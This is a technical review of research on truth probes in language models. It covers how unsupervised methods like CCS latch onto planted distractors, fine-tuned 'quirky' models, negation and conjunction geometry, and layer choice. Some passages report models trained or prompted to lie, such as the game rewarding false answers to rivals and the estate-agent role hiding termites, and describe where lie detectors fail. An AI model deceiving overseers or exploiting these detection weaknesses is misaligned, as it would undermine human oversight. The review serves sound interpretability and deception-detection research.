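*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) proposes that the constraints of the architecture should make features linearly decodable. If this theory is right, the restriction to linear probes is justified, but Alice's opinions should also be linearly decodable for the same reason.

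The probes in these transfer experiments were trained with labels that identified the direction to find. Defending CCS requires evidence that training without labels finds the same direction when the data also contain another consistent feature, such as a character's opinions. Training should find that direction from most random starting points, without the researcher using labels to choose the layer or the prompt. The tests by Canavan and colleagues suggest that existing methods don't meet this standard.

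## What the probe finds when another feature is stronger

To test whether CCS picks out truth over other features in practice, Farquhar and colleagues added a second feature to the texts and compared each probe's answers with both the truth and the added feature. They used three language models: T5-11B, which Burns and colleagues had already tested; T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained further to follow instructions; and Chinchilla-70B, a larger model that generates text from left to right. They took activations from the encoder's output in the T5 models and from layer 30 of 80 in Chinchilla.

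Besides CCS, they tested PCA on the pair differences and k-means, which sorts the differences into two groups of neighbouring points. They used a random probe as the lower comparison and a probe trained with labels as the upper one. In the first four of their five experiments, they changed only the prompt, keeping the same questions, layer and training procedure. They ran each method with 50 random seeds and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept only the run with the lowest loss. The paper presents most accuracies as plots, without exact figures.

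### Random words

The first experiment used IMDB film reviews. The ordinary prompt is a review followed by a sentence that gives the answer "positive" or "negative". The modified prompt adds a word after the answer, "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. Both texts in a contrast pair have the same added word.

On Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods classified the reviews well with the ordinary prompt. With the modified prompt, their accuracy fell to 50%, and PCA and k-means sorted the reviews by their random word instead. CCS results depended on the seed, and many of the 50 probes matched the random words on every review.

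It isn't obvious how a probe can learn a word that both texts share, since the word should cancel when the researcher subtracts one activation from the other. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* explains it by assuming that the model also represents combinations of features, along directions of their own. In a simplified version, each activation has the form

x = q + r·w + s·a + t·d + r·s·e

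Here q depends on the review. The number r is 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", s is 1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative", and t is 1 if the text is true and −1 if it is false. The vectors w, a and d mark the random word, the answer word and truth, and e marks the combination of the two words. Half of the "positive" texts end in "Banana" and half in "Shed", so the e's cancel in the "positive" mean and centring doesn't remove them. The difference between the two centred activations of a pair is then

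2t·d + 2r·e

where t refers to the "positive" text. Truth and the combination both change sign within a pair, so a probe along d and a probe along e can both have a CCS loss near zero. If the two vectors are at right angles, PCA picks the longer one. A labelled probe can find d even when e is much longer. A component like e seems useless for predicting text, but the results suggest that Chinchilla has one.

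The modified prompt also changes the probe's input from the activation at the answer word to the activation at the random word. Truth may be less prominent there, as it was at the full stop in Schouten and Bloem's tests. Adding "Banana" to every text would have shown how much of the drop comes from the position alone.

The probes didn't always learn the random word. On DBpedia, where the task is to choose the topic of a text, the top principal component for Chinchilla corresponded to truth and the second to the random word. PCA and k-means remained accurate there, while CCS sometimes found truth and sometimes the random word. The random word affected probes on T5-FLAN-XXL less than on the other two models, though some CCS probes still learned it.

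### A character's opinion

The second experiment used an opinion instead of "Banana", because few real texts end in that word. The modified prompt introduces Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gives her view of the review, which is randomly positive or negative. On Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's view accurately and the actual sentiment poorly, and the results of CCS no longer depended on the random seed. This effect required only one mention of Alice's view on Chinchilla and T5-11B, but several on T5-FLAN-XXL.

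Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may simply detect whether the word attributed to Alice matches the answer at the end, rather than track her view as such. This match is again a combination of two words. Because everyone in the prompt copies Alice, her answer is also the most likely next word.

The third experiment used DBpedia and a prompt with three worked examples in which Alice names the topic of a text. In the modified version, she gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies. Farquhar and colleagues used only the other texts to decide which side of each probe meant "true", so a probe that gave Alice's answers would be wrong about companies and right about everything else. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla showed this pattern. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct topic.

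This result is less certain than the first two. T5-FLAN-XXL stayed accurate with both prompts, and the Cluster-norm paper failed to reproduce the effect on three other models. The wording is also ambiguous. The text ends with what Alice says, and given her habits, a wrong topic is a true report of her answer. A probe for the truth of the sentence as written would therefore also match Alice's answer.

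### Changes of wording and agreement between methods

The fourth experiment had no planted feature. It used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, each paired with a true or a false answer. The same questions and answers were used with three prompts. One had no introduction, another asked for a literal reading free of popular myths, and the last attributed the same instructions to a Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, both introductions raised accuracy, especially for PCA and k-means. The differences between prompts were less systematic on the other models, and most results on T5-11B were near chance. A researcher without labels could not know which prompt to use.

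The last experiment compared the answers of CCS, averaged over 10 seeds, with those of PCA. Two independent methods with accuracies a and b would agree on a share ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) of the questions, which is 0.74 for accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8. CCS and PCA agreed more often than this on every model and dataset. Farquhar and colleagues see this as support for Emmons's view that the consistency requirement contributes little. This comparison is weak, though, because any two reasonable methods will agree more often than independent ones if some questions are easier than others.

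### What the labelled probe recovered

Farquhar and colleagues report that the labelled probe worked well in all of their experiments. But they measured its accuracy on the training data, so their plots are better evidence. When the prompt included Alice's opinion, the activations formed two groups according to her view, and the positive and negative reviews were still separate within each group.

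Cluster-norm repeated the experiments on Mistral-7B and kept 30% of the data for testing. A probe trained with labels had an accuracy of 94% with the random words and 85% with Alice's opinion, while CCS scored 53% and 56%. The sentiment was therefore still linearly decodable, and CCS had found something else. A low score from an unsupervised probe does not show that the model lacks a representation of the answer.

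### Removing the distractor before training

Cluster-norm tries to remove the prominent feature without knowing what it is. It replaces the usual centring with three steps:

1. Average the two activations of each contrast pair. In the simplified model, the average is q + r·w, because the other terms change sign within a pair and cancel.
2. Group these averages with a clustering algorithm. The team used HDBSCAN, which looks for dense groups and doesn't need to know their number in advance.
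3. Centre and rescale the activations separately in each cluster, and within a cluster separately for each answer word.

CCS or CRC-TPC then trains on the result as before. If one cluster holds all the "Banana" reviews, r is 1 for all of them, so the "positive" mean in that cluster contains w + a + e. Subtracting this mean removes the combination of the two words along with the answer word. The truth component remains because t still takes both values. For the same reason, truth is missing from the averages, so the clusters can't form around it.

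Centring works only if each cluster has a balance of the two right answers, but the team allowed clusters as small as five pairs. If the two answers are equally common, one in sixteen clusters of that size will by chance have the same right answer for every pair, and centring will then remove all of the cluster's truth component.

The table gives accuracies in per cent on Mistral-7B, averaged over 50 probes. The last three rows repeat the wording experiment on CommonClaim, a set of true and false claims. The team centred the test data in the ordinary way, because a new text may not belong to any of the clusters:

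| Test | Labelled probe | CCS | CCS with Cluster-norm | CRC-TPC | CRC-TPC with Cluster-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 94 | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 |
| Alice's stated opinion | 85 | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 |
| Claims, no introduction | 81 | 66 | 65 | 66 | 66 |
| Claims, literal reading | 81 | 73 | 74 | 79 | 79 |
| Claims, Professor Smith | 81 | 76 | 76 | 79 | 79 |

In the test with random words, Cluster-norm closes more than half of the gap between the unsupervised methods and the labelled probe, and it also helps on the five other models. With Alice's opinion, it helps CCS a lot but barely helps CRC-TPC.

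Cluster-norm doesn't change the effect of wording, because the introduction is the same in every text of a dataset and so can't split the texts into clusters. The Cluster-norm team believes the prompt makes the model simulate a more knowledgeable speaker, and says their method doesn't separate the model's own knowledge from simulated knowledge. The labelled probe scored 81% with all three prompts, which suggests a simpler account. The answers were equally decodable each time, so the introduction may only have made truth more prominent. But the team trained a new labelled probe for each prompt, and these probes may have used different directions.

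The simplified model shows why a speaker's beliefs are hard for cluster-norm to handle. Let c be −1 for texts about companies and 1 for all others. Alice's answers in the third experiment correspond to a component t·c·f, where f is some vector. In a cluster of company texts, this component is −t·f. Both −t·f and t·d average to zero there, so centring removes neither. Cluster-norm removes combinations of a shared feature with the answer word, but not with truth.

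### Models fine-tuned to make mistakes

The false opinions in these experiments were part of the prompt, whereas Mallen and colleagues trained false opinions into the models. They fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 datasets. The resulting 96 "quirky" models answer correctly for Alice and make systematic errors for Bob. For example, Bob places every city east of Greenwich in the northern hemisphere and accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

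The activations in Bob's contexts still encoded the correct answers. A probe trained with labels on the final layer in those contexts reached an AUROC of 0.862 for the correct answers to hard questions, compared with 0.867 in Alice's contexts. Training such a probe requires labels for the questions the model gets wrong. The main test therefore used labels only for Alice's easy questions (the easiest quarter) and scored the probes on Bob's hard ones (the hardest quarter).

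Each score places a probe's AUROC on a scale from a floor (0) to a ceiling (1). The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to reproduce Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. The floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87, so the best score, 0.75, corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.79.

The first column of scores in the table covers all models and datasets. The others are for Mistral 7B with one wording per dataset, with ten or more wordings, and with those wordings inside a frame that always ends in the same question:

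| Probe | Labels | All models | One wording | Many wordings | Many, same ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the prompt | yes | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Difference of averages on the prompt | yes | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | yes | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Difference of averages on contrast pairs | yes | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
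| CCS | no | 0.54 | 0.67 | −0.01 | 0.52 |
| CRC-TPC | no | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.64 |

When the texts are worded in many different ways, the two unsupervised methods lose nearly all of their performance, while the probes trained on labels lose much less or none. Ending every text with the same question largely restores the unsupervised methods' scores. Varied wording therefore seems to act as a distractor, even though nobody added it for that purpose.

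Scores also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. CCS scored 0.93 on the sentiment of reviews, as high as the best probe trained with labels, but only 0.35 on entailment questions, where logistic regression on contrast pairs scored 0.86.

The results also depended on the layer. Probes at early layers detected little. In the middle layers, labelled probes trained on Alice's contexts usually still gave the correct answer in Bob's, but in later layers they sometimes switched to Bob's answer, which is also the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe's advantage over guessing is at least 95% of the best layer's, a rule that requires only Alice's data. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, for instance, they take the first layer that reaches 0.88.

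CCS and CRC-TPC rarely switched to Bob's answers. Their performance on Alice's easy questions predicted their performance on Bob's hard ones quite well, while probes trained with labels were less predictable. This makes unsupervised probes easier to judge in advance, although their scores on the easy questions were low.

Both methods can also be trained on Bob's questions, because they need no labels, but doing so lowered their scores. On entailment, CCS fell to −0.04, slightly below the floor. This is probably because the correct answer and the model's answer coincide in Alice's contexts but compete in the combined data, where the hard questions weaken the truth component further. Mallen and colleagues conclude that the two methods' real strength is that they tend to find features that don't depend on who is speaking.

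The quirky models are a favourable case in one respect, because Alice's contexts required them to keep computing the correct answers. A model that always gave false answers might not compute the correct ones. On the other hand, several datasets ask whether Bob *thinks* something is so, which arguably makes Bob's false answer the right one.

### When truth and the expected answer coincide

A probe trained on labelled data can switch from tracking the truth to tracking the model's output in later layers, because the two always matched in its training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates this problem in a simple game. The prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The required answer is therefore the true bit for allies and its opposite for rivals, so on rival prompts a probe that ranks the required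 answers perfectly has an AUROC of 0 for the truth.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it answered falsely in every test with a rival. At the final layer, a labelled truth probe trained only on allies had an AUROC of 0.006 with rivals, while a probe trained on both had 1.000. The comparison is not quite even, because the second probe had about twice as many examples, and the bit being probed was easy to retain because it was in the prompt. Still, a score far below chance can come from the probe's training data alone, even though such a score could suggest that the model had learned to hide the truth.

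Unsupervised training leaves the same ambiguity if every speaker in the data tells the truth.

### Tests on Llama 3.1

Canavan and colleagues ran similar tests on a newer model than Chinchilla (2022) or T5 (2019), the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They paired a correct and an incorrect solution to each GSM8K problem and asked which was better. When the prompt also mentioned a professor whose answer matched one of the two solutions at random, most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution lowered accuracy by less than five points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than two. The planted features that did the least harm were also the most superficial.

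The experiments also tested naturally occurring features. The LIAR dataset contains statements by politicians and other public figures, labeled for accuracy and political leaning. Every method's answers matched leaning better than accuracy when the prompt was about leaning, and almost every method still sorted the statements by leaning when the prompt was about accuracy. The exception was a group of methods that combined many principal components. Simply prompting the model also failed, so the problem is not confined to probes.

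Cluster-norm did not appreciably improve either CCS or PCA on the professor test. The professor's answer is a different number in each problem, so the pair averages may not form two clear groups as they do with "Banana" and "Shed". Distractors in real data are probably more like the professor's answers than like the random words.

When all the GSM8K solutions in the training set were correct, CCS and PCA did much worse than with balanced data, but when all were incorrect, they did at least as well. Centring should remove the truth component in both cases. Some of it may survive because it is stronger for some solutions than for others and centring subtracts only its average, but that doesn't explain why the two cases differed.

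Even unmodified datasets can contain a stronger feature. On COPA, Schouten and Bloem found that the most consistent direction tracked whether an outcome was pleasant. The first principal component of the pair differences had an accuracy of 54% on this dataset, and the second had 71%. On RTE, a set of entailment questions, the figures were 49% and 68%. Picking the second component requires labels, but the results suggest that near-chance scores on these datasets are due more to the choice of direction than to a lack of information in the model.

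### Checks for a new method

Anyone who proposes an unsupervised probe should plant a feature that is independent of truth, then compare the probe's answers with both the feature and the truth. Accuracy on truth alone can't distinguish a probe that follows the planted feature from one that has learned nothing, because both score about 50%. In real data the strongest feature often correlates with truth, which hides the failure. If a professor is right 80% of the time, a probe that tracks the professor's opinion is 80% accurate. Cases where the professor is wrong show whether the probe tracks the opinion or the truth, so researchers should report accuracy on them separately. They should decide beforehand, on other data, which side of the probe counts as true.

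Papers should report results from all seeds. If half of the probes find truth and the other half find a random word, the mean accuracy is 75%, even though no single probe scores near that. Papers should also include results for the random probe and a labelled probe, both scored on held-out questions, and disclose any use of labels to choose the layer, prompt or seed. Canavan and colleagues, for example, used the layer where CCS worked best on the unmodified problems, which a researcher without labels couldn't have identified.

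The test data should include speakers who are systematically wrong, both in the prompt and, as with Bob, in the model's training. For comparisons between prompts or models, Jayabahu recommends keeping one probe fixed. On Llama-3.1-8B, probes retrained for each of 14 prompts had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single probe applied to all 14 stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. In the most extreme case, the retrained probe scored 0.080 on deceptive answers and the fixed probe scored 0.986 on the same answers, although both were perfect on held-out honest answers and so could not be distinguished by testing on those alone.

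A researcher can also check for competing features before training by looking at the eigenvalues of the contrastive eigenproblem, but a single large eigenvalue could still correspond to the professor's opinion.

Finally, some tests should use unbalanced data, and some should include questions without a correct answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political value judgements, to which a good probe would give intermediate scores. None of the unsupervised methods gave clearly more confident scores to the mathematics than to the politics, and CCS partly sorted the texts by dataset.

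## Whether probes hold up under negation, conjunction and counting

The labelled probes in these tests were the standard for judging the unsupervised ones. Their labels kept them from following Alice's opinion or the word "Banana", but a labelled probe can also learn a substitute for truth if the two coincide in every training sentence. Logic helps expose this, because a probe that tracks truth should still work when a researcher inserts "not" into a sentence, joins two sentences with "and", or states how many items on a list meet some condition.

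### Negations that score backwards

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained an early truth probe, with three hidden layers, on activations from Meta's open model OPT-6.7B. They used 6,084 labelled statements about six topics, such as animals, companies and scientific facts. They trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could succeed only by using something the topics had in common. It generally did well, which suggested that it had found a representation of truth.

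Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt the probe for LLaMA 30B, a model with 60 layers, and tested it on negations. For example, they turned "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives accuracies in per cent at three late layers. In the columns marked "some negations", the training data also included negated statements about the other of the two topics:

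| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, some negations | Companies | Negated companies | Negated companies, some negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 | 74.2 | 43.1 | 59.6 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 | 76.6 | 46.0 | 62.9 |
| 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 | 72.2 | 55.5 | 56.7 |

About half of the negated statements are true, so guessing would give about 50%. Without negations in training, five of the six scores are below that. One substitute for truth that Levinstein and Herrmann suggest is "true and contains no negation". A probe for that property would label every negated sentence false and get about half of them right. To get only 37% right, a probe must often score false negations above true ones. A measure of how well the words fit together would have this effect, because "earth", "orbit" and "sun" fit together with or without "doesn't".

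Adding some negations to the training data raised accuracy to between 53% and 63%. Levinstein and Herrmann take this as a sign that the original probes had not found truth. However, the probes tested on negated facts were trained on only 550 negated statements, about 3% of their training data, so they could fit that data almost as well without accounting for negation. Levinstein and Herrmann agree that more such examples would probably produce better probes.

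Levinstein and Herrmann also trained CCS on pairs made of a sentence and its negation. The losses were low, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At layer 56, the average output was 0.990 for affirmative sentences and 0.012 for negated ones, so the probe had learned to detect negation. Centring didn't prevent this, because it removes only the difference between the two groups' averages. The published figures come from probes with a hidden layer of 100 units, which may tell the groups apart by the spread or shape of their activations. But the other designs they tried did no better, so the hidden layer can't be the whole explanation.

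### One direction for truth and one that reverses

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure on negations with two directions in activation space. They approximate the activation of a statement by

a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for statements with the same topic and polarity. τ is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and p is 1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true whatever the polarity. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does the same for affirmative statements, but among negated statements the false ones lie further along it than the true ones.

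The product τ·p is 1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for the same two sentences with "Spain" in place of "France". So t_P, like one of the directions from the contrastive eigenproblem, separates sentences that name the right country from those that name a wrong one. It behaves like the measure of how well the words fit together.

Suppose that activations have only two coordinates, with t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2). A simple probe uses half the difference between the average true and the average false activation as its vector w. Trained on the two affirmative sentences below, it has w = (1, 2). Trained on all four, it has w = (1, 0). The last two columns give w·(a − μ), and a positive number counts as "true":

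| Statement | Truth | a − μ | Trained on affirmatives | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Spain | false | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Spain | true | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | false | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The probe trained on affirmatives gets both affirmatives right and both negations wrong. It also violates negation consistency. The sigmoid turns the scores 5 and 3 into 0.99 and 0.95, so the outputs for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" add up to almost 2 instead of 1.

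Negations don't always come out backwards. For a true negated statement, the score of this probe is

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_P is longer than t_G, as in the example, the probe labels true negations as false and false ones as true. If t_G is longer, the probe classifies negations correctly. If the two are equally long, it can't separate true negations from false ones.

The example also shows why, in principle, a sentence and its negation make a good contrast pair. The difference between the activations for the two sentences about France is (2, 0), which lies along t_G, and their sum is (0, 4), which lies along t_P. Negation consistency favours small sums, so it should lead CCS to t_G.

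Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions by least squares at layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used simple statements and their negations on six topics, such as the locations of cities, Spanish translations and the symbols of chemical elements, and held out each topic in turn for testing. Along t_G, the AUROC was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. Along t_P, it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. Five other models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families had a similar pair of directions.

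They also built a classifier, TTPD, that uses each statement's projections onto t_G and onto a direction that distinguishes affirmative from negated sentences. It includes the second projection because the two kinds of sentence need slightly different thresholds. On topics left out of training, TTPD had an accuracy of 93.9%, while ordinary logistic regression had 94.6%. A standard probe therefore handles negation without a special design if its training data contains enough negations. CCS averaged 84.8%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points between runs. It was also trained on pairs of sentences and their negations, so training on such pairs doesn't necessarily give CCS the near-chance accuracy that Levinstein and Herrmann found.

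TTPD was more useful on sentences unlike the training data. True and false comparisons such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" separate along t_G but not t_P, as if the model treated them as neither affirmative nor negated. TTPD classified 98% of these correctly, while logistic regression averaged 90% and varied widely from run to run. Bürger and colleagues also had the model play roles such as an estate agent with an incentive to hide termites. On 104 replies that were clearly honest or clearly lies, TTPD reached 94%, logistic regression 79% and CCS 73%. But the model nearly always lied when it had an incentive to, leaving only six honest replies from such scenarios, so the test can't reliably show whether the probe detects the lie or the incentive.

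Some of TTPD's errors came from its threshold. It misclassified about 200 false statements about cities as true, even though t_G separated true from false statements perfectly on that topic (AUROC 1.0). The threshold had been learned from other topics and was too low for this one.

### What "and" and "or" add

Conjunctions and disjunctions should be harder for a model than negations, because the model has to evaluate two statements and combine the results. Bürger and colleagues used "and" or "or" to join pairs of statements on the same topic, such as the locations of Al Ain City and Jilin. A direction trained on affirmative and negated statements separated true from false compound sentences well, and adding compound sentences to the training data barely improved it. TTPD classified both conjunctions and disjunctions more accurately than logistic regression or CCS did.

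*Probing the Geometry of Truth* repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B with the same statements. It compared four probes trained on labelled data: logistic regression, the difference of averages, a linear support vector machine (which maximizes the gap between the two classes), and a network like Azaria and Mitchell's. All four ranked conjunctions and disjunctions better than chance on every topic, but did worse on disjunctions for animals, chemical elements and Spanish words.

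These rankings are weaker evidence for logic than they seem, because a probe could produce them by counting how many of the two parts are true:

| True parts | "A and B" | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | false |
| 1 | false | true |
| 2 | true | true |

True conjunctions always have more true parts than false ones, and the same holds for disjunctions. A probe that counts the true parts and ignores the word between them would therefore have an AUROC of 1 on each set. Even a probe that read only the second part would have an AUROC of 0.79 on the conjunctions. Bürger and colleagues made each part true with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71, so that half of the conjunctions are true. The second part is true in every true conjunction but in only 41% of the false ones.

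"And" and "or" give different results only when one part is true and the other is false. Such statements make up 83% of the false conjunctions and, on five of the six topics, all of the true disjunctions. A probe that adds up the parts would need a different threshold for each word, which may be why the CCS probes on Llama 2 and Llama 3 70B did worse on disjunctions than on conjunctions. Measuring accuracy on both sets together with a single threshold would test such a probe properly.

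Some evidence suggests that compound sentences involve more than the two directions t_G and t_P. After Bürger and colleagues removed the plane of these directions from the activations, a probe trained on affirmative and negated statements about cities failed on other topics. When they added conjunctions to its training data, it performed well again on conjunctions and disjunctions from those topics, so the activations contain some further feature that compound sentences share. This feature accounts for little of the variation, since no third principal component stood out.

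### The model, the probe or the layer

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* disputes that the failures on negation are the fault of the probes. It trained its four kinds of probe on affirmative statements in eight Llama models and tested them on the negations of the same statements. The experimenters counted an AUROC above 0.5 as a success:

| Models | Topics on which probes succeeded, out of six |
|---|---|
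| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 |

More capable models did better, and from Llama-2-13B-Chat onward the choice of probe hardly mattered. The paper concludes that the inconsistency lies in the language model and that simple labelled probes are good enough when the model represents truth clearly. As a control, probes were also trained on a Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. Their AUROCs on statements about animals were 0.50 to 0.58, compared with 1.0 for probes on the trained model. This shows that the probes rely on something the model learned in training, but that could be which words belong together rather than truth, since a network with random weights has learned neither.

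The low bar of 0.5 and the use of only one layer per model also weaken the comparison. The experimenters chose the layer where the averages for true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group, much as Bürger and colleagues had done. This criterion compares true and false statements within one dataset at a time, where t_P separates them as well as t_G does, so it can favour a layer where probes are accurate on affirmative statements but don't generalise to negations.

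*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* avoided this choice by probing every layer. The researchers used four instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2b and Gemma-2-9b, and report mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. To explain why probes for simple facts on that model reversed negations in layers 4 to 10 but not in the middle layers, they measured how much of the truth-related variation in the activations lies along each of the two directions:

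| Layer of Llama-3.1-8B | Share along t_P | Share along t_G |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.10 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| 16 | declining | larger than t_P |

These shares fit the formula |t_G|² − |t_P|². Its value is negative at layer 7, where probes get negations backwards, close to zero at layer 12, and positive from layer 16 on, where probes generalise. Bürger and colleagues studied layer 12, and the researchers argue that the two-dimensional plane found there is a stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions.

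*Probing the Geometry of Truth* also probed the 8B model at layer 12. If the two directions are about equally strong there, small differences between topics could put a probe just above or just below chance, and success on four topics out of six is about what one would expect. The mixed result may reflect the layer more than the model's capability. Results on Gemma-2-2b also suggest this, because probes for simple facts generalised well to negations on that model even though it has 2.1 billion parameters, fewer than a third of Llama-2-7B's.

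Layer choice doesn't explain everything, as the positions of the layers show:

| Source | Model | Layers | Probes trained on affirmatives, tested on negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levinstein and Herrmann | LLaMA 30B | 52, 56 and 60 of 60 | mostly below chance |
| Bürger and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 12 of 32 | fail |
| *Probing the Geometry of Truth* | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 of 32 | above chance on four of six topics |
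| *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* | Llama-3.1-8B | all 32 | reversed in layers 4 to 10, correct in the middle layers |

Levinstein and Herrmann probed the last layers, where results from the newer model suggest that probes should succeed. Their probes may have failed on negation because LLaMA 30B represents truth less consistently than later models, because its last layers mostly serve to predict the next word, or because the more varied statements in their data are harder. Probing all 60 layers of LLaMA 30B and all 32 of Llama-2-7B would help to decide between these explanations. If probes on those models handled negation at some other depth, the models would not be the cause of the failure.

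Other evidence does support the view that the language model matters. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) compared four lie detectors, including two activation probes, on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When prompts induced the models to lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models. But the probes did much worse on models that had learned to lie in training, so their success also depended on how a model acquired its behaviour.

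### Counting and arithmetic

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* also made the statements harder in steps. It used nine tasks with 1,000 to 2,000 statements each, half of them true, and kept 30% of each set for testing. All of the factual tasks use the same kind of knowledge about cities, so they differ mainly in what the model has to do with it. The last column shows how much of the variation in the activations at layer 25 lies along the probe's direction:

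| Task | Example (some shortened) | Share of variation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| F0: one fact | The city of Paris is in France. | 17.0 |
| F1: negation | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | 13.6 |
| F2: conjunction | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. | 29.3 |
| F3: two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. | 3.3 |
| F4: five cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund. | 1.1 |
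| F5: six cities, two counts | Exactly 2 of these cities are in Germany and 1 is in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston. | 1.1 |
| A1: one operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1.0 |
| A2: two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | 0.7 |
| A3: three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | 0.5 |

When the researchers trained and tested probes on the same task, the probes for F0 to F3 were almost perfect from the early to middle layers on. Probes for counting and arithmetic became accurate only in much later layers, and on the harder tasks they never became as accurate. On A1, the AUROC was still about 0.65 at layer 12. At layer 25, A1 was the only arithmetic task on which true and false statements formed visibly separate groups.

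Transfer between tasks got much worse at the same point. At layer 25, a probe trained on F0 worked well on negations and conjunctions but did much worse on F4 and F5. Training on a harder task didn't help, as a probe trained on F3 had an AUROC of 0.57 on F4, compared with 0.82 for one trained on F4 itself. Probes trained on A1 lost much of their performance on A2 and more on A3, and probes trained on A2 stayed below 0.65 on A3.

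The researchers varied the length of the list to find what makes F4 hard. Performance fell when the list grew from two cities to three, and adding a fourth and fifth made little further difference. With two cities, a model can check whether both are in the country, which is a conjunction and requires no counting.

The boundary may lie there because the probe adds up the true parts. "Exactly 2 of 2" is true only for the highest possible count, so such a probe ranks these statements correctly. "Exactly 2 of 3" is true for a count of two but false for one or three, so no threshold on the sum separates the true statements from the false ones. To make these statements linearly separable, the model itself must compare the count with the number in the sentence. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but it fits both the near-perfect scores on F2 and F3 and the drop at three cities.

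They argue that the poor transfer from F3 to F4 isn't due to a lack of ability in the model, because a probe trained on F4 can decode truth there. But an AUROC of 0.82 is low enough that the model could still make many mistakes, and the experiments didn't record its answers. If the model often miscounts, even a perfect probe for its judgements would score poorly against the correct labels. The harder statements are also longer, and the probes read only the last token, before the model could write out any intermediate steps. None of the models has more than 9 billion parameters, so transfer might fail at a different level of difficulty in larger models and reasoning models.

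More varied training data could make probes less dependent on one kind of statement. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* cites Liu and colleagues (2024), who found that probes trained on a single task failed on others but generalised better after training on more than 40 datasets. It also cites Haller and colleagues (2025), who corrupted the input statements instead of making them harder and likewise found truth probes more fragile than earlier work had assumed.

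Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) object to dividing statements into true and false and propose probes with more than two classes. If a sentence is neither true nor false, the same holds for its negation. In consistency training, outputs of 0.5 for both would satisfy negation consistency, but the confidence term of CCS would push them apart.

### Asking the model for a judgement

Most truth probes read activations from a bare statement, which doesn't prompt the model to judge whether the statement is true. To test the effect of asking for a judgement, the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before each statement in the same nine tasks and "Answer:" after it, then trained new probes.

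On F0 to F2, the new directions were almost at right angles to the old ones in early and middle layers. They were more similar in the last layers for counting and arithmetic. Probes trained on bare statements often failed on the new activations, most consistently on F3 to F5. On F0 and F1, they lost much of their performance at particular layers. Differently worded requests for a judgement, however, led to very similar directions. A model may therefore process a statement differently when it has to assess it than when it merely reads it.

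In control prompts, replacing the final colon with a full stop changed little, but leaving out "Answer:" removed most of the effect, even though the prompt still asked whether the statement was correct. Two other controls kept "Answer:" at the end but opened with either the meaningless "Green table running bright." or the neutral instruction "Read the following sentence." The directions still differed from those for bare statements in most layers, though less than with a real question, so part of the change comes from the altered text alone. The model is also about to give its verdict at "Answer:", so the activation there may represent its next word as much as the truth of the preceding sentence.

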